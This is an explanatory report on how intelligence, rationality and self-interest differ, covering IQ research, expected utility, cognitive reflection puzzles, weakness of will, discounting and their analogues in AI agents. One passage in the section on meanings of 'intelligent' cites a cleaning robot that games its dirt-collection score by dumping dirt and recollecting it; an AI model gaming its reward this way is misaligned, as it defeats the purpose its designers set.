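# Intelligence, rationality and self-interest: how they differ in people and in AI agents

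## What do intelligence, rationality and self-interest mean?

Intelligence is the capacity to reason, learn and solve problems. Rationality means having beliefs that fit one's evidence and acting in ways that best serve one's goals, given those beliefs. Self-interest is concern for one's own welfare. In everyday speech, people treat these as one trait and expect a "smart" person to decide sensibly and look after herself. Similarly, they often expect a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) to pursue its goals consistently and protect itself.

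Intelligence concerns what a mind can work out, rationality concerns whether its beliefs fit its evidence and its actions fit its goals, and self-interest concerns whose good it aims at. Knowing one of these does not settle the other two.

### Intelligence as psychologists measure it

*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) repeats a much-cited definition of intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that covers reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. The word "general" rests on a statistical finding. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. John Carroll found it in every one of the more than 400 twentieth-century studies he re-analysed. In each, a single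 common factor, which psychologists write as *g*, accounted for around 40% of the differences between people's scores, sometimes more. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to one test, measurement error, and good or bad days.

*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) compares general intelligence (*g*) to performance in a decathlon. Someone who excels in one event usually does well in the other nine, so we can speak of an athletic *g*. If athletes each began to train for a single event, results in one event would predict the others less well, and athletic *g* would weaken even if no one became less athletic.

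Nobody knows what causes *g*. It may reflect one underlying capacity, or it may arise because every test draws on a sample of many small processes and the samples overlap, as Godfrey Thomson argued a century ago. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistic *g*, which is well established, from the theory that *g* is a real thing in the head. The statistic is still useful. Deary and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.8 between test scores at about age 11 and national examination results at 16.

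For AI systems the usual word is "capability", and their test scores show the same pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found a general factor. Krakauer found that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, far more than in people. Some of that is an artefact, because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which raises the correlations regardless of how the models work internally. On a set of four benchmarks, the share explained by one factor fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived, although the later figure rests on only four models.

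Finding a common factor in both people and models also does not mean that it consists of the same abilities in each. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and models a search game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should not reopen an empty one. People struggled to remember which boxes they had opened. Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version even when given the complete record of moves.

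### Rationality, and how to calculate it

*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) gives the standard definitions of two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is holding beliefs in proportion to the evidence. Instrumental rationality is choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given what one believes.

One of their problems shows what epistemic rationality requires. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also comes out positive for 5% of people without the virus. If someone chosen at random tests positive, how likely is she to have the virus? Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the right answer is roughly 1 in 51, or 2%, though the most common answer is 95%. A patient who believes 95% and demands treatment may be acting quite sensibly on her belief, but the belief is wrong.

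For actions, the standard measure is expected utility. The computer scientist Stuart Russell traces its history in *If We Succeed* (2022). In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld proposed averaging the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with utility, meaning how much an outcome matters to the person. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions of consistency (someone who likes tea better than coffee, and coffee better than milk, has to like tea better than milk) chooses as if maximising expected utility. Preferences and actions that fit together in this way are coherent. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

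EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(s | a) is the probability the agent gives to an outcome if she takes the action, and U(s) is how much she values that outcome.

Suppose a woman must get across town for an appointment. Arriving on time is worth 100 to her and arriving late is worth 0. A taxi costs her 10 whether she arrives on time or late. She believes she has a 70% chance of arriving on time by bus and a 95% chance by taxi.

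- Bus: 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 = 70
- Taxi: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × (−10) = 85

She should take the taxi. If she agrees with all these numbers and takes the bus anyway out of habit, she is instrumentally irrational. If she thinks the bus is on time 95% of the time, its expected utility rises to 95, and taking it is the right choice given her beliefs. If the bus has actually made her late every third morning this year, her mistake is epistemic.

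Rationality depends on expected results, so if the taxi breaks down, she was unlucky but no less rational. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, illustrates this with a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that fell off an airliner. Being rational does require him to look both ways first, because gathering useful information that is easy to get raises expected utility.

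In the formula, U can measure anything. Whether the woman is on her way to a job interview or carrying medicine to a stranger, the rational choice is the same if the numbers are the same.

### Self-interest, as distinct from wanting things

A self-interested person's U includes her own welfare as a final goal, something she wants for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) lists several kinds of account. In some, welfare is the satisfaction of a person's desires (most plausibly only those about herself). In others, it is the possession of goods such as knowledge or virtue, whether or not she wants them. Others combine the two.

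A person can do what they most want to do without being self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two soldiers, one who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him and another who pushes someone else onto it. Both do what they most want. If that were enough for self-interest, the two would be equally selfish, and no conceivable behaviour could count against the claim that everyone is self-interested.

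An agent can have preferences without being self-interested. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but that preference is about a position on a board, not about how things go for the program. People can also protect themselves for the sake of others. A father who gives up drinking only so that he can keep supporting his children is guarding his health as a means to that end. Self-protection is therefore weak evidence of self-interest until we know what it is for. Some philosophers, called rational egoists, hold that reason requires each of us to pursue our own welfare, but that is a further claim and doesn't follow from the definition of rationality or self-interest.

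Consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be a certain creature, is separate from intelligence, rationality and self-interest. A person can be vividly aware of a craving and still reason badly about it, and Russell points out that a machine could pursue disastrous objectives without becoming conscious. Evidence that a system reasons well or acts on its goals therefore does not settle whether it feels anything.

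### Two meanings of "intelligent"

AI researchers often use "intelligence" for something closer to rationality. According to Russell, some early researchers tried to imitate human thought when the field took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, but the prevailing view measured a machine's intelligence by how well its choices should serve the goals it has. *Intelligent Agents*, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, similarly defines a rational agent as one that always selects the action with the best expected score on some performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. Russell and Norvig want design principles for successful agents, which they describe as "systems that can reasonably be called intelligent". The designer chooses the measure, and a bad choice does not make the agent less rational. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for dirt collected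 can maximise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea into mathematics. From a survey of psychologists' and other definitions they distilled the phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, which is anything that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 3-bit description would have a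 weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description would have a weight of 1/1,024. Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the agent's overall score, which adds up its expected rewards across all these environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very low intelligence by this measure because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no procedure computes K for every case, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls Υ unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. This report includes it because it is the clearest statement of one way the word "intelligence" is used.

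Under that usage, "intelligent but irrational" is nearly a contradiction. An agent that could work out the best move but makes a different one collects less reward, which lowers its V and therefore its Υ. Υ does not separately measure unused ability. The contradiction is not complete because Υ is an average, so an agent can score well overall while failing badly in a few places. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the "effect" of capacities such as planning and reasoning. They grant that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense with no goal to apply its intelligence to, but reply that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

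*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a proposal for aligning AI with human interests, still uses the word this way, stating that intelligence implies instrumental rationality "by definition". But disciplines do not divide neatly over whether intelligence includes rationality. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose definition appears beside several others in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), defines intelligence as a capacity, namely how efficiently a learner turns experience into new skills. And the psychologist David Wechsler, whose name is on some of the most widely used IQ tests, included the ability to "think rationally" in his definition. Stanovich and West have a good answer to Wechsler, which is that the test questions look nothing like measures of decision making, whatever the definitions mention. In practice, psychologists score a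 capacity that people may or may not use when it matters.

Both meanings are legitimate, but the success sense is poorly suited to asking whether more intelligent people, or more capable machines, act more rationally, because it makes the answer "yes" by definition. From here on, this report uses "intelligence" to mean the capacity, whether or not it is used, and "capability" to mean the same in an AI system. The drawback, which Legg and Hutter identified, is that we can observe only performance, and a poor performance may come from someone who could not do the task or from someone who did not try.

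### A doctor who smokes, and three other cases

A lung specialist who smokes a pack a day is still intelligent. She can read the studies and work out the risk for a smoker of her age.

Whether a doctor who smokes is rational depends on what she believes, what she values and whether she acts on her own judgement. If she estimates her own risk as she would a patient's, her beliefs about the risk are rational. If she has convinced herself that she will be one of the lucky ones, she is judging the evidence in favour of what she wants, which psychologists call myside bias. She may also have concluded that, all things considered, she ought to stop, but smoke anyway. Acting against one's own judgement of what is best is called weakness of will, or akrasia. Keith Stanovich uses a broader term, dysrationalia, for irrationality despite adequate intelligence. But if she has thought it over and sincerely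 values the pleasure more than the years she expects to lose, smoking may maximise her expected utility, and an observer who calls her irrational is judging her by his goals instead of hers.

The weak-willed doctor has plenty of self-interest. She wants a long and healthy life for its own sake, but she acts against that desire by smoking. It would be a mistake to conclude from her smoking that she doesn't care about herself or doesn't understand the risks.

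Intelligence, rationality and self-interest can also diverge in other ways. The gambler in the table below plays roulette to get richer. He knows that he loses about 2.7% of what he stakes on average, because a wheel with 37 pockets pays only 35 to 1 on a single number, but he keeps betting to win back his losses.

| Case | What can it work out? | Do beliefs and actions fit evidence and goals? | Whose good does it aim at? |
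|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | A great deal about chess and nothing else | Yes, within the game | Nobody's: its goal is a won position |
| Self-sacrificing rescuer | As much as most people | Yes, if he wants above all to save the others and sees no better way | Other people's |
| Clever gambler | The exact odds against him | Beliefs yes, actions no | His own |

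## How can someone who reasons well still act irrationally?

A gambler can correctly calculate the odds against him and still bet. Several steps lie between being able to solve a problem and acting on the solution. A person has to notice that the problem needs thought, set aside the first answer that came to mind, know the rules the problem calls for, keep up the effort until she has finished, and then act on her conclusion. Failing at any of these steps is enough to produce an irrational belief or action.

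### Dysrationalia and the three-part mind

Stanovich coined "dysrationalia" to make a point about learning disabilities. Specialists often diagnosed dyslexia, for example, when a child read much worse than her IQ score predicted. In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) pointed out that this method depends on what IQ tests cover. If the tests leave out some mental skill, a person can score well and still lack it, and anyone can then define a new disability around that gap. He used irrationality as his "demonstration proof" of this.

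One of Stanovich's examples was a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, which admits only people with high IQ scores. Of those surveyed, 44% said they believed in astrology and 51% in biorhythms, the idea that fixed cycles govern a person's mood and health. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that Stanovich had no theory of why intelligent people become irrational and no way to measure their irrationality. He also feared that the word would become a label for people whose beliefs Stanovich did not share, and noted that nobody had conclusively disproved astrology. Stanovich replied that he was criticising how people arrive at their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. That is the right standard for epistemic rationality, but it weakens his example, because the survey recorded what Mensa members believed and not how they came to believe it.

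The theory Sternberg had asked for came later, most fully in Stanovich's books of 2009 and 2011. Psychologists already distinguished fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, effortful thinking ("System 2"). Stanovich kept System 1, which he calls the autonomous mind, and split System 2 into two parts.

The autonomous mind is the set of processes that run automatically once triggered, such as recognising a face or recalling that two times two is four. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to reason step by step about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. Stanovich calls this separation "decoupling". The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and habits of thought, such as whether she looks for contrary evidence before deciding. Its main function, in Stanovich's account, is to detect when an automatic response needs interrupting.

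IQ tests mostly measure the algorithmic mind. People taking an IQ test know they have to think hard, and the questions are clear, with few tempting wrong answers. In *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, a Beautiful Minds interview with the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, Stanovich contrasts these questions with the problems psychologists use to study irrationality, where a wrong answer is attractive and nothing warns the reader about it. People also get no warning when a salesman makes them an offer.

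In a review of Stanovich's *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, the philosopher Cathal Woods (2012) asks what triggers the reflective mind. If it takes deliberate thought to notice that deliberate thought is needed, something must prompt that earlier thought, and so on without end. If the noticing is automatic, the most reflective people owe their reflectiveness to a process that looks like part of the autonomous mind. It is probably safer to treat the three minds as different jobs than as separate mechanisms, but a person can still be good at one job and bad at another.

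### Noticing the problem and overriding the first answer

*Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich's article for Scientific American, includes a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. More than 80% of people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

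Most people can work through both possibilities when they are forced to because "cannot be determined" is not an answer option. So they have the ability but otherwise lack a signal to use it. Stanovich reports that the tendency to consider both possibilities unprompted is only weakly related to intelligence.

The best-known problem of this kind is about a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so

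2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10, and *x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents. *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić, 2019) uses the bat-and-ball problem to show what each of the three minds does. The autonomous mind produces "10 cents", the reflective mind has to question that answer, and the algorithmic mind has to do the sum. Almost everyone who questions the first answer can do the sum.

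Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 comes to mind. The other asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 48. The answer is day 47, though many say 24. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students, including some at some of the most selective universities in the United States.

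| Where | People tested | All three right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 61 | 48% | 7% |
| Princeton | 121 | 26% | 18% |
| Harvard | 51 | 20% | 20% |
| All locations | 3,428 | 17% | 33% |

The samples are small, and the Harvard students all belonged to one choir, so the table is weak evidence about which university has more careful students. But about half of the MIT students missed at least one problem they could surely have solved.

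Frederick had good evidence that people got the bat-and-ball problem wrong because of the tempting answer, not the algebra. They did much better when he asked about a banana and a bagel that cost 37 cents together, with the banana costing 13 cents more. The algebra is the same, but no answer springs to mind. On the bat-and-ball papers he often found "10" crossed out beside "5", and never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents had no sense that the problem was hard. They guessed that 92% of others would get it right, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%. *Heuristics and biases* describes a more general pattern in which the more strongly people feel that a first answer is right, the less likely they are to check it.

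According to Woods, Stanovich classes the bat-and-ball error as a failure to start overriding the first answer. If that fully explained the error, a warning should prevent it. Meyer and Frederick tried many warnings in 59 later studies with more than 72,000 participants. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes two of these studies, in which the bat and ball cost $110 together and the bat cost $100 more than the ball. When the researchers told people to consider whether the answer could be $5, most still wrote $10. When they told people that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter it, 23% still got it wrong.

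Meyer and Frederick sort people into the "reflective", who answer correctly the first time, the "careless", who correct themselves once they learn that 10 is wrong, and the "hopeless", who cannot or will not correct themselves even then. Only the careless fit Stanovich's diagnosis neatly. Marginal Revolution would have preferred a version with money at stake, since some participants may have been joking, but doubts that this explains the result. I am less sure about the 23% who failed to copy out a 5, because copying takes no reasoning and they may simply not have been reading.

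People can reach a right answer without reflecting. In think-aloud studies that Nick Byrd describes in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, about 20% to 80% of correct answers came without any sign of second thoughts, with the bat-and-ball problem at the high end. Stanovich accepts that this happens. Someone who has practised a rule long enough can apply it automatically, so their first answer is correct. Byrd adds that mathematical puzzles may measure skill with numbers as much as the habit of checking.

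### Having the right knowledge and keeping up the effort

Checking a first answer doesn't help someone who lacks the tools to find a better one. Stanovich borrows the psychologist David Perkins's word "mindware" for such tools, which include the rules of probability, logic and scientific testing. The disease-test problem from the previous section, with 1 person in 1,000 infected and 5% false positives, shows what happens without them. The rule that a person needs is Bayes' rule, which combines the test result with how common the virus was to begin with:

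P(virus | positive) = (1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.02

The top of the fraction is the chance that a random person has the virus and tests positive. The bottom is the chance that a random person tests positive, infected or not. People who answer 95% know that 5% of healthy people test positive, and wrongly conclude that 5% of people who test positive are healthy. The real figure is 98%, because healthy people vastly outnumber infected ones. If the virus affected 1 person in 10, the same test result would mean a 69% chance of infection.

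Someone who has never learned that the starting rate matters won't find the mistake by thinking harder about the "95%". Stanovich and West note that medical staff often make it too. A similar gap in knowledge affects how people judge treatments. In an example from Scientific American, 200 of 275 treated patients improved, and most readers conclude that the treatment works. But 50 of the 65 untreated patients also improved, which is 77%, compared with 73% of the treated patients. Only readers who know about control groups look for the improvement rate among untreated patients.

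People can also have mindware that is false. A roulette player who thinks red is "due" after a run of black correctly applies a false rule and loses money. Stanovich calls this contaminated mindware, and he is pessimistic about fixing it by teaching, because the player's problem is having learned too much of the wrong thing.

Even with the right knowledge, a person may not finish the reasoning. Woods gives the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. This sounds fine but has the same form as "all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects". To see that the first argument is invalid, a reader has to keep setting aside her knowledge that roses are alive. Many people begin to do this and then slip back into judging whether the conclusion is true.

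According to Stanovich, the reflective mind starts an override and the algorithmic mind sustains it. Woods doubts that the two processes are so separate, since continuing a dull task may require repeatedly deciding not to stop. If he is right, a person's willingness to think affects whether she sustains an override as well as whether she starts one, and an IQ score taken under exam conditions will overstate how well she reasons in everyday life.

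### Weakness of will

Someone can get through all of these steps, reach the right conclusion, and still not act on it. Frederick asked some of his participants how much they procrastinated compared with other people. Those who had solved all three problems rated themselves about the same as those who had solved none.

Philosophers have argued about this since Socrates, who held that nobody knowingly does what is worse. On his view, a person who takes the second drink must think, at that moment, that it is the better option. Aristotle thought this contradicted the plain facts, but he kept part of it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he compares the weak-willed person to someone asleep or drunk, who has knowledge but isn't using it. Such a person can recite the right words, as a drunk man can recite verses. Aristotle also distinguished two kinds of weak-willed people. Some act on impulse without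 deliberating, and they resemble the careless student who writes "10 cents". Others deliberate and then fail to stick to their conclusion, and they are the ones who create the puzzle.

Donald Davidson gave the puzzle its modern form in a 1970 paper, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" He set out three claims that each seem true:

1. If a person wants to do *x* more than *y*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will do *x* if she intentionally does one of them.
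2. If she judges that *x* is better than *y*, she wants to do *x* more than *y*.
3. People sometimes intentionally do *y* although they judge that *x* is better and believe they could do it.

The first two claims together rule out the third. Davidson responded by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. A person may judge that *x* is better in the light of all her reasons, yet not conclude unconditionally that *x* is better. She acts on her unconditional judgement, which may favour something else. She then doesn't contradict herself, but she breaks the principle that a rational person acts on the judgement that takes in all her reasons.

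In his example, a man has just settled into bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He concludes that he would do better to stay in bed, because his teeth are strong and getting up will spoil his sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. A person can therefore be weak-willed by acting out of duty, not only by giving in to pleasure.

Critics reply that Davidson has shifted the problem without solving it. His account doesn't allow for someone who concludes without reservation that she should put out the cigarette but smokes it anyway, as many smokers would say they do.

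In 1999 Richard Holton argued instead that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. Suppose the lung specialist resolves on Sunday to stop smoking. On Monday a colleague offers her a cigarette, and she decides that one won't matter in such a stressful week. When she lights it, she is acting on her current judgement, so she is not akratic in the traditional sense. But she made the resolution to get her through moments like this one, and she dropped it for no good reason. A smoker who thinks he ought to stop but has never resolved to do so acts against his judgement without breaking any resolution.

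The two accounts describe different failures. Both occur, and they call for different kinds of help. Someone whose judgement shifts under temptation may benefit from a reminder of why she made the resolution. If she still agrees with the resolution but smokes anyway, she needs something else, such as not having cigarettes in the house.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Holton's account raises the question of why someone's judgement should shift as temptation gets closer. Part of the answer may lie in how people value delayed rewards. The psychologist James Mazur proposed a simple formula in 1987, based on experiments with pigeons, and researchers have since fitted it to many people's choices:

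V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is how much a reward is worth to someone now, A is its size, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Because D is in the denominator, value drops steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. The curve is a hyperbola, so this pattern is called hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose a woman's k is 1 per day. This makes her much more impatient about money than most people, but it keeps the arithmetic easy. She can have 50 in 10 days or 100 in 13 days. The table shows how much she values each option as the days pass.

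| Days until the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100, three days later | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/14 ≈ 7.1 | The 100 |
| 2 | 50/3 ≈ 16.7 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 | Neither |
| 0 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 | The 50 |

At first she sensibly plans to wait for the larger reward. Once the smaller one is less than two days away, she changes her mind, although she has learned nothing new and neither reward has changed.

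Impatience alone does not cause this. Suppose another woman values every reward 10% less for each day of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. Ten days before the 50 arrives, it is worth about 17 to her and the 100 is worth about 25. When the 50 arrives, it is worth 50 and the 100 is worth about 73. She prefers the 100 by the same ratio throughout, so she sticks to her plans even though she may be impatient.

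The reversal is incoherent, and it can cost money. Someone who holds a promise of the 50 would pay a small fee today to exchange it for the 100. Ten days later she would pay another fee to exchange it back, leaving her with the original promise but without the money she paid in fees.

One impatient choice doesn't show that someone discounts hyperbolically. Frederick offered people a hypothetical choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Waiting pays the equivalent of 280% a year, but 40% of the people who had solved all three of his problems took the smaller sum, as did 65% of those who had solved none. Their choice is hard to justify unless they needed the money urgently or distrusted the promise. To find a preference reversal, though, a researcher has to ask the same person twice, once when both rewards are distant and once when the smaller one is close.

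### Gym contracts and Newton's shares

Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier looked for such failures outside the laboratory in "Paying Not to Go to the Gym" (2006), using three years of records from 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Over their membership, they paid about $600 more than they needed to.

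Buying a flat-fee contract could be a rational choice for members who expected to be lazy, because each extra visit is free and that might push them to go. But this doesn't explain why members who had stopped going kept paying for an average of more than two full months after their last visit before they cancelled. Nor does it explain why people on monthly contracts, who paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a year.

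DellaVigna and Malmendier favor the explanation that members were overconfident about their future self-control. Members expected to go more often than they did, and to cancel promptly if they stopped. This combines two of the failures above. On any given evening, a member stays home because the comfort is immediate, and when signing the contract, the member underestimates how often this will happen. The data cannot show how much each failure contributes, and they include no measure of intelligence. They do show that the errors persist even when people are spending their own money and get feedback every month.

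Isaac Newton is a famous example of a brilliant person who lost money foolishly. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko reconstructed Newton's investments from ledgers and other archival records in a 2019 paper. Newton had invested successfully for years and held shares in the South Sea Company, a British trading company that took over much of the government's debt. As the price climbed in the spring of 1720, he sold at a large profit. In June he began buying back at much higher prices. The shares reached almost £1,000 that summer and fell below £200 by the end of the year. According to a story that goes back to his family, he lost £20,000, which would be millions of pounds today.

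Newton's case is enough to show that great intelligence doesn't guarantee good financial judgement. He had run the Royal Mint for two decades, so his mistake is hard to blame on ignorance of money. But we can't learn from one case how often intelligent people make such mistakes, or whether they make them less often than others. People retell this story because it is about Newton, and they are much less likely to record or repeat one about a mathematician who sold in May and stayed out.

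The loss by itself does not prove that he was irrational, either, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Buying the shares back does count against him, because he had already judged them worth selling, the price was now far higher, and he was abandoning the caution that had served him for years. Even so, the ledgers record only his trades, and he may have had a reason that looked good in June.

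### How much of this is really error?

Some psychologists think that research of this kind makes people look more foolish than they are. Thinking takes time and effort, and nobody has enough of either to check every first impression. Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules of thumb often work as well as complex calculation, and sometimes better, in the settings where people use them. For example, a fielder catches a ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, without computing the ball's path.

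Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths made the idea precise in their work on "resource-rational analysis" (2020). They ask which way of thinking gives the best results after subtracting what the thinking costs:

net value of a strategy = expected utility of the resulting action − cost of the time and computation

Suppose a correct answer to a puzzle pays $1, and checking would catch any mistake. If a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that her first answer is wrong, checking is worth 30 cents to her, and she should do it if avoiding the effort is worth less than that to her. If she thinks the chance is 2%, checking is worth 2 cents, and she may reasonably not bother.

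This account explains many bat-and-ball errors. Frederick's participants earned nothing extra for a right answer, and those who said 10 cents thought the problem was easy, so not checking was sensible. But they had badly misjudged the problem's difficulty, and the account doesn't explain that earlier mistake. It also does little to explain why some people kept their answer after learning that it was wrong, unless they had stopped trying.

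Gigerenzer has a better defence of people who fail the disease-test problem. In 1995, he and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that much of the difficulty comes from stating the problem in percentages. When they restated problems like it as counts of people (1 infected person tests positive, and so do about 50 healthy ones), the share of answers that followed Bayes' rule rose from 16% to 46%. People meet counts in everyday life far more often than conditional probabilities, so the original wording understates what they can do. But more than half of the answers were still wrong with the easier wording, and real patients often get their results in percentages.

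In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich concedes that the vast majority of automatic responses are rational. He says that what matters is whether the setting is "benign", meaning the usual cues are reliable, or "hostile", meaning they mislead, sometimes because another person has arranged them for his own profit. A rule of thumb that helps a shopper at a market stall may mislead her in a casino. Gym contracts are at least somewhat hostile, because the club gains when members overestimate how often they will come.

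A promised reward may never arrive, and Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that someone who is unsure how big that risk is can reasonably discount hyperbolically. But his argument doesn't justify the change of mind. If ten days pass and the promise still stands, she has evidence that waiting is safer than she feared, which is a reason to hold out for the 100.

Limited time and computation are the weakest explanation for irrational behaviour when the person has already worked out what to do. A gym member who hasn't been for two months needs no difficult calculation to see that she should cancel, but she may put it off because cancelling is a nuisance. Newton had weeks to consider his purchases. The lung specialist has weighed the evidence and concluded that she should stop smoking, and she still agrees with that conclusion as she lights the next cigarette, so a faster brain or more time to think would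 not help her.

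## How closely do intelligence and rationality go together in people?

Psychologists look beyond single cases such as Newton's by giving many people tests of both intelligence and rationality and correlating the scores. A correlation of 1 means that scores on one test exactly predict scores on the other, and 0 means that they don't help predict them. Published figures run from about 0 to about .70, and a 2025 study of twins concluded that intelligence explains nearly all of the differences in rationality. Much of this disagreement comes from which tests the researchers chose and how they presented them.

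### Single puzzles and sets of puzzles

Stanovich and West report correlations of about .20 to .35 between intelligence and performance on various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, including tests of whether people consider base rates and whether they look for evidence against a hypothesis. They conclude that intelligent people are still prone to many kinds of irrational thought.

Correlations like these can understate the real relation for two reasons. Much of the research used university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population does. A correlation shrinks when everyone's scores are close together, which is why height predicts success at basketball less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. The other reason is measurement error. A rationality test may have only a few questions, so one lucky guess can change someone's score a lot. Psychologists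 describe how dependable a test is with a number from 0 to 1, its reliability, and the correlation they can expect to see is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tried to get around both problems. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 in Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. Each person took ten tests of reasoning, memory and attention, and four tests of rationality:

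- **Card selection.** Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. Which two cards would you turn over to test it? The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break it. On average, participants got fewer than 1 of the 10 problems right.
- **Conjunctions.** Linda sounds like a typical feminist activist. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? She can't be more likely to be both things than to be one of them, but most people choose both.
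- **Stereotypes.** A sample contains 996 women and 4 men. A description of someone picked from it at random sounds like a man. The person is still probably a woman, unless the description fits men at least 249 times better than it fits women.
- **Medical tests.** These problems resemble the virus problem from earlier, with different numbers.

Scores on the stereotype problems correlated .33 with scores on Raven's Matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. The reliabilities of the two tests were .46 and .81, respectively. Dividing .33 by the square root of .46 × .81, which is about .61, corrects for the tests' imperfect reliability and gives a correlation of .54. A correlation near the top of Stanovich and West's range can therefore reflect a considerably stronger relation between the underlying abilities.

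Burgoyne and colleagues applied the same idea to all the tests at once. They estimated "latent" factors, meaning whatever several tests have in common once measurement error is removed, and found a correlation of .54 between general intelligence and rationality. The square of this correlation, 29%, is the share of the variation between people that the two have in common. A model that forced the correlation to be 1 fitted the data much worse. After the researchers accounted for intelligence, the rationality tests still had something in common, which could be a habit of reflection, a knowledge of probability, or merely a similar question format.

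Some of the link between intelligence and rationality seems to come from attention control, the ability to stay focused on a task despite distractions. One test shows the word "RED" in blue letters and asks for the colour of the letters. Accounting for attention control reduced the correlation between rationality and the ability to solve new problems from .56 to .32. This fits the idea that reasoning well requires holding back one's first answer. But attention control and problem-solving ability were at first so closely correlated (.93) that the researchers had to drop one of the attention tests to tell them apart, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

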